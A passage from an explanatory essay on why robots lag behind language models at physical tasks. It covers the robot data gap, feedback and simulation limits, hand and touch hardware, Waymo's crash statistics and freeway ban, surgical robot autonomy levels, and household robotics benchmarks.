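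This success is only weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because programming also has abundant data and automatic checking. Erdil himself relied partly on the availability of data in making the forecast. Skills on which the two explanations disagree provide a better test. Walking is ancient, unconscious and nearly universal, so Moravec's argument implies that it should be among the hardest skills to build, yet humanoid robots now routinely learn it in simulation. Legal work is recent and takes conscious effort, so it should be easier, yet Lee sees no transformation of law like the one in programming. The availability of data, feedback and good simulators fits both cases better than evolutionary age does.

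The warning against using human effort as a guide to machine ability still holds. A system that passes a bar exam may be unable to carry a tray, and the reverse is also possible. It also remains true that machines became expert at many symbolic tasks before they could do ordinary manual ones, and this still needs explaining.

### Data: the 100,000-year gap

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. Robots need records that pair camera images with what each motor did at that moment, and almost nobody had a reason to keep such records.

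The roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, measured the shortage of robot data by converting both kinds of data into time. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot data from teleoperation amounted to about one year. At a rate of one year of data per year, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

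Goldberg cites the reading-time figure rather than deriving it, but a rough calculation for text alone gives a similar result. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that a token averages three quarters of a word, and that someone reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years.

The estimate rests on three large assumptions, which are that an hour of robot data is equivalent to an hour of reading, that robots need as much data as language models do, and that the rate of collection stays constant. Goldberg doesn't believe the third, and uses the figure to argue for faster ways to collect data. The other two could be wrong in either direction. A five-year-old who can button a shirt has had five years to learn it, not 100,000, so the figure reflects how much data current methods use rather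 than how much the skill requires.

Recording 100,000 years of data means recording 876 million hours, which about 44,000 people could do in ten years of full-time work. At 20 dollars an hour, their wages would come to about 17.5 billion dollars. Robots, cameras and management would cost extra, and the recordings would have to cover many homes, objects and tasks, because a robot would learn very little about anything else from a million hours of handling the same towel. But a rich company or a government could pay to reduce the shortage of data.

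Companies have started to collect data on physical tasks. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours, or about five months of continuous recording, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. Private efforts aim much higher. The startup Generalist AI has sent thousands of grippers to people around the world, who wear them like gloves while opening bags of chips or fastening zip ties. The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* reports a target of 500,000 hours, or 57 years. If the company reaches that target and the hours prove useful, Goldberg's ratio would fall to about 1,750 to 1.

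**Video of people** is the cheapest substitute. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it by Goldberg's count, including a lot of cooking and laundry. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York for free so that it could sell robotics companies the video from cameras in its cleaners' caps. But flat video doesn't directly give the position of each finger in three dimensions, and it doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed. Software can track hands approximately, but Goldberg considers the results too imprecise for robots to learn from reliably and expects no full solution in the foreseeable future.

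**Pooling data across robots** would let each recording help train more machines. A robot foundation model is a neural network that learns from many tasks and robots how to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Pooling is harder for robots than for text because the same motor command has different effects on different robots. A joint rotation that lifts a cup with one arm can knock it over with a longer one. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that a model exposed to enough different bodies and surroundings learns to adapt to new ones. After the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, a Skild model kept control of a four-legged robot even when engineers sawed its legs in half. That result is impressive, but it concerns walking. For handling objects, Pathak's claim is still mostly a prediction, and he has a commercial interest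 in it.

Goldberg's preferred answer is robots that earn money while they collect data. He recommends starting with a narrow job, such as sorting parcels, and combining machine learning with older engineering methods that use explicit geometry and physics. Engineers can test and replace each part of such a system separately, which makes it reliable enough to sell before it can do everything. Ambi Robotics has collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, or about one every seven seconds of robot time. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out.

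Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in this approach, and 22 years of sorting is much less varied than 22 years of household chores. Still, his plan partly answers what Pathak calls the "chicken-and-egg problem", that robots need data to become useful but must be useful before they can collect data at work. Ambi has already moved from sorting packages to stacking them, which is a very different skill. It is uncertain how far a company can get by moving from one related job to the next, and none has yet gone from handling parcels to working in kitchens.

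### Feedback: who decides whether the bed is made?

A language model can write a program and run it against tests that show within seconds whether it works. Mathematics now has something similar in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lee gives this automatic checking as a main reason for the rapid progress in both fields, because companies can let a model make huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that succeed.

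Making a bed has no such score. Someone has to judge whether the sheet is smooth enough and then pull it off before the robot can try again. A failed program usually does no damage, but a robot that fails may tear the sheet or break its own finger. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) includes the cost of such reward signals among the basic facts for judging how hard a task is for AI.

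An automatic score isn't always enough, either. In 2017 researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail. The simulator could tell whether the nail had gone in, but when the researchers rewarded only that, the program did not learn. It began with random movements, which almost never drive in a nail, so there was almost nothing to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for steps such as picking up the hammer, and the program learned in 50 hours of training but held the hammer awkwardly. When they also supplied 25 demonstrations by a human, it learned in about six hours and with better technique. So demonstrations show a robot what to do and also help it succeed often enough to learn from trial and error.

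Some physical tasks are easier to check than some symbolic ones. Narayanan points out that a model cannot write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate, accurate judgement on each. A parcel sorter, though, can scan a barcode to check whether a package reached the right bin. Machines have advanced faster with symbols partly because symbolic work includes the most easily checked tasks, and the rest of it may not follow at the same speed. Lee expects most white-collar professions to change slowly, because they depend on clients and colleagues whom nobody can simulate. If he is right, partial AGI is further off than the progress in programming suggests, since it requires matching humans at every symbolic task, including those a computer cannot check.

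### Simulation: why walking transfers and hammering does not

Practising in a simulator could solve the problems of both data and feedback, and it largely has for walking. In 2025 the robotics company Figure built a virtual copy of its humanoid and had the copy attempt to walk millions of times, gaining what the company described as years of experience in a few hours. The real robot walked when Figure installed the resulting software. Almost every company that makes humanoids now teaches them to walk this way.

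Training robots to walk in simulation works because "the floor doesn't do anything," Brian Machado, chief executive of the startup Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. A floor stays where it is when a robot steps on it, so the simulator calculates little beyond the robot's own body. Developers also vary the simulated terrain thousands of times, so the software cannot depend on any exact slope or surface and treats the real floor as one more variation.

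An object in the hand moves, bends and slips in response to the hand's movements. Goldberg says simulators misrepresent the constantly changing contact between edges and surfaces, the slight deformation of materials, and friction, which depends on irregularities too small to see. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The learning process can make the problem worse because it rewards whatever works in the simulator, including tricks that rely on its mistakes. The awkward hammer grip of 2017 worked partly because the simulated friction was inaccurate, and it would probably have failed with a real hammer.

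Some researchers hope that training in varied simulations, which worked for walking, will also work for handling objects. A team at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 different settings, or less than four minutes in each. A real robot trained on this data could put an apple on a plate and do several other tasks with rigid objects. The team did not attempt to insert parts into tight holes or to handle cloth, rope, food or liquids. Those categories include laundry, much of cooking, and most of what a surgeon touches. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, is optimistic, but most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI did not share his optimism. The result does show that the range of tasks robots can learn in simulation can grow, since picking up varied rigid objects was once a hard case.

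### Hands, touch, heat and speed

Better software cannot help a robot that lacks a suitable body. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, has listed what general-purpose robots are missing, starting with hands. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it on a single measure, with up to 27 independent movements or thousands of sensors in one fingertip, but none combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. The tiny sensors wear out under heavy use.

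Factories mostly use grippers that are simpler than human hands. The most common robot hand still has two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, writes in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. He also says that shippers have worked around the problem by moving towards soft packages that suction cups can grip easily. Changing the objects works well in a warehouse, but few families would replace their dishes to suit a robot.

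Brooks's main argument is that companies training humanoids on video leave out touch, which dexterity depends on. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, because engineers had already spent decades learning to capture, store and transmit them. Telephone engineers worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, camera makers did similar work for pictures, and writing has preserved language for thousands of years. No comparable technology exists for recording what a hand feels and playing it back.

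His best evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after the researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one.

The demonstration shows how much touch contributes, but she did light the match. She could see it, and she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles. A robot with poor touch might likewise be slow and clumsy rather than incapable. That would keep it below the standard of a skilled human, but perhaps not out of homes. Teleoperated robots can already fold towels using open-and-close grippers, with almost no sense of touch and a precision of one to three centimetres.

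The historical half of Brooks's argument is weaker. He admits he was astonished that language models succeeded without direct experience of the world, which he and most other researchers had thought necessary. Robots might likewise learn without touch. Brooks also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, though his argument about touch doesn't depend on which kind of robot one prefers.

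Engineers are working to give robots a sense of touch. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group has built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the force on its joints. Using the glove produces a record of both movement and touch. DSIAC's *Highly Dexterous Robot Hand Can Operate in the Dark Just Like Humans* describes an earlier laboratory hand that works by touch, without vision. Cost remains an obstacle. Mike Xia, whose company Anvil Robotics sells robot hardware, told Sacra that a camera's parts cost about 12 dollars, while a sensor for force and twisting has traditionally cost a couple of thousand.

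A robot's speed, strength and heat output are hard to improve separately because each affects the others. A robot that moves faster has less time to react and hits harder if it collides with someone. More powerful motors add strength but produce more heat and drain the battery sooner. According to Newman, a human-sized robot already gives off about twice as much heat as a person, and it can't cool itself by sweating. Two-legged robots typically run for a few hours between charges, but he expects this to matter less because an owner can swap the battery.

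Some of these limits depend on the job. A household robot can take all night to do the laundry, but a robot cook or nursing aide that works slowly is of little use. A robot on wheels can be heavier and carry a bigger battery, though it can't climb stairs. Safety is difficult for any design, because a robot can't always stop safely when something goes wrong. A self-driving car can usually pull over, while a humanoid that freezes may fall on the person it was helping or leave a pan on a hot stove.

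### Which causes are permanent?

None of these obstacles seems impossible to overcome. People learn to cook, drive and perform surgery, and if Erdil is right about the genome, they learn most of this within their own lifetimes. That proves that a physical system can have these skills, but not that engineers can soon build a robot that has them.

Physical trials take longer than symbolic ones, and this is the closest thing to a permanent difference between them. A computer can check a thousand programs in the time a robot takes to fold one shirt, and no algorithm can speed up the movement of real cloth. Companies can run many robots at once, but each one costs money, takes up space and needs repairs. Better simulators would replace some physical trials, and learning methods that need fewer trials would make the delay matter less.

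The shortage of data is the obstacle that money is most likely to overcome, if recordings of people turn out to be good enough for training robots. Progress in simulating contact depends more on research. Better algorithms could also reduce the amount of data robots need, since a robot that learned as efficiently as a child would need only a tiny fraction of Goldberg's 100,000 years of data.

Robot hardware will probably improve more slowly than software. Chips became exponentially cheaper as their parts shrank, but a robot that lifts crates can shrink only so far before it is too weak to lift them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a guess by Brooks that today's robots might be four times larger than necessary, which would allow perhaps a fourfold fall in price. That estimate covers materials and size. Mass production could save more, especially on touch sensors, which few customers buy today.

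The most important uncertainty is whether robots need a rich sense of touch. If video and simple force sensors are enough, companies already know roughly what to buy, and progress depends mainly on how much they spend. If robots do need rich touch, as Brooks argues, companies need sensors and methods of recording touch that do not yet exist. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, before anyone starts on a product. That estimate is a rule of thumb based on the past, and it assumes that humans rather than AI do the research.

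## How well do machines drive and operate on patients?

Machines are much further behind people at some physical tasks than at others. Driverless taxis give hundreds of thousands of rides a week in American cities, and on the streets they cover they are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Surgical robots are common in hospitals, but surgeons control most of them directly, and none that US regulators had cleared by the end of 2023 could perform a whole operation alone.

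### Level 4 is not Level 5

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels by what the car does and what a person must still do.

| Level | What the car does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Drive |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
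| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | Sit in the driver's seat and take over on request |
| 4 | Drives in specified conditions | Nothing, as long as those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

The systems widely sold to drivers today, such as Ford's BlueCruise, are Level 2. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, and Level 5 cars do not yet exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund.

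Level 4 differs from Level 5 in where and when the car can drive. Engineers call a car's limits its operational design domain, which might be a mapped area, certain kinds of road or a range of weather. Inside those limits, a Level 4 car must handle its own failures, usually by stopping safely. The limits vary widely, so a shuttle that circles one campus at walking pace and a taxi service that covers a whole city can both be Level 4.

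Full AGI requires something close to Level 5 driving, because it has to match skilled humans. Someone who drives well in Phoenix can also drive on a Vermont farm track in winter, though perhaps with less confidence.

### Driverless taxis since 2020

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Machines can therefore learn some physical tasks before they learn some symbolic ones.

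Driving suits machines unusually well for a physical task. It counts as physical because it moves a passenger from one place to another, but the car never has to grip, bend or press anything. It controls only its steering, speed and signals, and has to avoid touching anything except the road. Simulated practice works well for walking because floors don't move, and roads don't move either. Even so, Waymo took 11 years from the start of the project to launch a public service.

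By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the safety page that Waymo maintains. An earlier edition of Waymo's page gave 220.6 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet added about 51 million in three months, or 3.9 million a week. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports nearly 4,000 vehicles and more than 500,000 paid rides a week. (Its figure of two million miles a week is too low to fit Waymo's own totals.)

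Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, its busiest month there so far (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars now drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger.

Waymo's rivals are much smaller or harder to assess. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox both run robotaxis in the United States, but Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls Waymo the virtually undisputed leader. It also reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. The truck developer Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on US highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

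All three robotaxi companies claim to be safer than human drivers, but only Waymo has published enough data for outsiders to check. US law requires the companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS counted 10 Zoox crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough that an ordinary driver would report them to the police, but without Zoox's mileage, outsiders can't compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

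### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. These are its results to the end of June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

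Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 183 for Waymo and an estimated 1,024 for human drivers. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

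Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because people do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. It divides the police figure by 0.68, which increases it by almost half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent, which is still large. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no such correction.

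IIHS reached a similar result using its own method. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22 per cent of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than human drivers', and they had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

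The two analyses agree much less about individual cities. Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS finds 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. They cover different years and different kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other. But Waymo's cars have similar injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, while its estimates for human drivers in the two cities are 6.71 and 1.95. The much larger improvement in San Francisco therefore comes almost entirely from the higher estimate for human drivers there. The overall result is more trustworthy than the figure for any one city.

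Raw crash counts are a worse guide than either analysis. Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line, but Waymo also does most of the driverless driving in the state. In Los Angeles, its crashes tripled last year as it put more cars on the road, while a Los Angeles Times analysis found that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

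Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. In some of those 88, another driver must have hit the Waymo from behind, which even a perfect driver could not always prevent.

The age of the cars explains little of the difference in safety between Waymo and human drivers. Some critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with all the cars on the road, including old ones and ones with distracted drivers, and think this mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles, in a paper still under peer review when Waymo described it. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than those in recent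 models.

Distracted and drunk driving are harder to adjust for, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in either state. Waymo's results therefore show that its cars are safer than the actual mix of drivers on the road. Full AGI must be safer than a good driver who is sober and paying attention, and the results don't show that.

Empty cars, which have no passenger to hurt, may also bias the comparison, but they probably explain only a small part of the difference. Airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which one opened are down by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

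### What can 271 million miles show about deaths?

Road deaths are so rare that proving anything about them takes a very long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to provide such proof.

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in the data they used. Suppose a driverless car is exactly as dangerous as that. In *n* miles it would cause an average of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *n* deaths, and if deaths happen independently, the probability of none at all is

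e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*).

This probability falls to 5 per cent when the exponent reaches about −3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. That gives *n* = 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would drive that far without a death only one time in 20. This is what people mean when they say that such a record shows with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers.

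Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Waymo now covers it in about 16 months. Its total in June was 271.3 million miles, slightly short of the threshold, which Waymo would have passed in early July at its usual pace.

But the calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's includes at least one. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

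To reach the same confidence, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles with one death, or about 578 million with two. Human drivers would average about three deaths in 271 million miles, and would have one or none about a fifth of the time by chance. So Waymo's record on deaths is encouraging but does not meet RAND's test. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately.

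Applying the 1.09 figure to Waymo has other problems. The figure covers every kind of American road, including rural highways, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the 271 million miles were driven by many slightly different versions. Pooling them is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the last, but a bad update could make the older miles misleading.

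Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take far longer than showing that it is no worse than the human rate. A fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take more than 40 years at Waymo's 2026 pace. The evidence on serious injuries is already much stronger, because Waymo's cars have had 3 such crashes against an expected 58, a gap far too big to be luck. That category includes deaths, so it would be surprising if Waymo's cars turned out to be deadlier than human drivers on the same streets.

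### Failures that crash rates miss

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The day after that, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

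Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere, but it continues to drive on ordinary streets. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo's safety statistics exclude freeways, so none of this affects them. The company also says the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. But a human driver who kept driving into construction zones would soon lose their licence. A low crash rate shows that a car rarely hurts people, which is only part of driving well.

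Waymo had already tried to correct the problem. In May it paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because they failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A recall here usually means a software update. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after those corrections.

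Something similar happened with school buses, which American drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, including one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for an update in December 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

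The cities in Waymo's comparison get almost no snow, so the results don't show how well its cars drive in it. Heavy rain has been a problem, and in May 2026 the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the evidence is also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

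Most of these failures look like failures of understanding rather than physical control. The cars can steer, brake and stay in a lane, but they go wrong when they have to work out what a row of cones means, what the police are trying to do, or how deep a puddle is. If that is right, better general reasoning could improve driving without new hardware, and progress towards partial AGI would help cars more than it would help a robot that can't hold a needle. This is only a guess, though, because a car has a second or two to interpret the cones, while a language model can often take longer.

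### Who helps when a car is confused?

When a Waymo car can't resolve a situation, it can contact a remote agent. It might send its camera views with a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and the agent answers or suggests a path. Remote agents do not steer. Only a response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

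Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving more than four million miles a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that no other US operator uses staff overseas.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much human labour remains. Seventy agents working around the clock supply about 11,800 hours a week. If the cars average 15 miles an hour in city traffic, they drive for about 267,000 hours a week. That is one hour of remote staff time for every 23 hours of driving, and the agents presumably spend part of that hour waiting for a call. The estimate leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, but it suggests that Waymo has removed most of the labour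 of driving rather than moved it to an office.

The other companies' arrangements are harder to judge. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) questioned seven operators and found large differences in their remote staff's qualifications and response times.

Remote help counts against a claim that the cars match skilled drivers on their own. But the cars do the physical work and people help with the thinking, whereas partial AGI would do the thinking and leave physical work to people.

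### How much do surgical robots do by themselves?

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2017) proposed a scale of autonomy for surgery. It resembles the SAE scale for cars but differs at the top, since a doctor still oversees a Level 4 surgical robot, while a Level 4 car needs no supervision.

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci, which a surgeon controls from a console |
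| 1 | Guides or steadies the surgeon, who stays in continuous control | An arm that stops a saw from leaving the planned area |
| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon sets and starts | A machine that mills bone to a set plan |
| 3 | Proposes ways to do a task, then carries out the one the surgeon approves | The STAR robot, in experiments |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None in use |
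| 5 | Performs a whole operation without a human | None |

The most familiar surgical robots are at the bottom of this scale. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) uses teleoperated surgical robots, in which the surgeon supplies the skill, as its example of robotics that involves no AI.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 86 per cent at Level 1 and 6 per cent at Level 3, and none higher. (Their version of the scale starts at 1, so the remote-controlled robots are in that group.)

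Some cleared robots cut patients without a person operating the controls. Machines have milled bone for hip replacements since the 1990s, following a plan that a surgeon makes from a scan. A newer system, AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue with a water jet along an outline that the surgeon draws on an ultrasound image. In both cases the surgeon makes the important decisions beforehand and watches, ready to stop the machine. Neither robot has to pick anything up, and surgeons can clamp bone in place. Loose, slippery organs are much harder to operate on because they change shape whenever an instrument touches them.

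### Stitching bowel and clipping ducts

A team led from Johns Hopkins University built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which has stitched soft tissue inside living animals. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues described the experiment in *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (2022). An anastomosis joins two ends of bowel with a ring of stitches, and a badly placed stitch can let the contents leak into the abdomen. The robot had to place each stitch in tissue that moved as the animal breathed.

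STAR measured the tissue with a three-dimensional camera and generated several plans for where to put the stitches. An operator chose one, and the robot sewed. Researchers tested it on four pigs, which they kept alive for a week to see how the joins healed. Its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons working by hand or controlling a robot. But sewing was the only part of the operation it did, and we can't learn much about rare complications from four pigs.

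STAR relied on planning and control methods that its engineers had designed for this one job. In July 2025 the same Johns Hopkins laboratory, working with Stanford, reported a robot that had learned its task from recordings of people. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the robot to clip and cut the duct and artery of a gallbladder, which is one stage of the gallbladder operation.

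The system has two neural networks. The first takes in camera images and outputs the next step as a short instruction in English. The second turns the instruction and the images into movements of the robot's arms. If a gripper misses the duct, the first network can issue a correction, such as an instruction to move an arm slightly to one side. These corrections bring the robot back to positions like those in its training data. Outside those positions it tends to make further mistakes, so small errors would otherwise accumulate.

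The researchers trained the system on about 17 hours of demonstrations using 34 pig gallbladders, then tested it on eight it had not seen. Each test involved 17 tasks, such as gripping the duct, placing a clip or making a cut. The robot completed all of them on all eight organs without anyone taking over, in about five minutes per organ. It made errors along the way and corrected itself about six times per organ.

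All eight organs came from dead pigs and were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. People had already cleared away the tissue that normally hides the duct and artery, so the robot did not have to find them. It also did not free the gallbladder from the liver afterwards. Finding the right structures matters because the worst common mistake in this operation is cutting the main bile duct instead of the cystic duct.

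The 100 per cent success rate also comes from only eight organs. A robot that failed 31 per cent of the time would still get through eight organs without a failure about one time in 20, so the experiment can't rule out a failure rate that high. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 out of every 1,000 operations. By RAND's reasoning, a robot would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury to show that it is no worse.

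Long, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical embodied intelligence for generalized task autonomy in laparoscopic robot-assisted surgery*, trained software in simulation and used it to automate five assisting tasks on animal tissue outside the body. They then tried three of the tasks in a live animal. The software handled a moving, living body, which the gallbladder experiment did not test. But the trial was less ambitious than that experiment, because the tasks were short ones that support a surgeon.

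Together these experiments cover living tissue, long sequences of steps and learning from demonstrations, but none combines all three. Combining them would be the natural next test, and it would still come well before a trial in patients.

### Why is surgery behind driving?

Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week. At 15 miles an hour, that means the fleet records about 1,600 hours of driving every hour, while the gallbladder robot had 17 hours of surgical demonstrations in total. Waymo collects this data while carrying paying passengers.

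Surgery has plenty of potential data, however. Surgeons perform more than two million operations a year with da Vinci robots, and each one pairs camera images with the exact movements of the instruments, a kind of record most other robots lack. This data is hard to obtain and use because patients have a right to privacy, hospitals and a manufacturer hold the recordings, and someone has to connect each movement with how the patient did weeks later. If those problems can be solved, surgical robots could learn from far more data than household robots can.

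Errors can kill in both driving and surgery, so the fields differ more in whether the machine can avoid an error by stopping. On a city street, a self-driving car that can't interpret a situation can usually brake and wait, though this holds up the drivers behind it. Stopping is less safe on a freeway, which may be one reason Waymo didn't offer freeway rides until 2025. A surgical robot can often pause while it is clearing tissue, but it can't safely wait once an artery is bleeding.

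Testing is also harder in surgery. Waymo spent years testing its cars with a person behind the wheel, and on most of those miles nothing went wrong. A surgeon at a console could supervise a robot in the same way, but the robot could make a wrong cut in an instant, and the surgeon couldn't undo it by taking back control.

How much labour a machine saves also depends on who takes over from it. One remote agent is on duty for every 43 Waymo cars, because most calls for help can wait a few moments and can often be answered with a sentence or a click. A surgical robot at Level 2 or 3 needs a surgeon ready to finish by hand throughout the operation. The hospital still pays for that surgeon's time, so a robot that does nine tenths of an operation perfectly might save no surgical labour.

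## How much household work can robots do?

Robots can vacuum floors without help, and the best experimental ones can fold shirts and make espresso. None can do all the chores in an ordinary home. In the latest BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest held in simulation, the second-placed team's software completed 41 per cent of its attempts at 100 household tasks. Families can already order a humanoid called NEO, but its maker relies on remote workers for chores the robot has not learned.

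### Why is a home a hard test?

Factory engineers can deliver the same part to the same spot every time and keep people out of a robot's way. Furniture, cupboards and people's habits differ from home to home. *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) calls the home chaotic, with children, pets and many breakable things, and notes that a Roomba works there because it has only one job. A vacuum can also bump into a chair leg without doing much harm.

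Small changes greatly affect software that learns by copying. One BEHAVIOR task involves a tray of bacon in a fridge. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that the tray stood at the same height in all 199 training demonstrations, but was on a shelf about 41 centimetres lower in seven of the ten public test arrangements. A person would reach down, but a robot that has only reached to one height has no example to copy.

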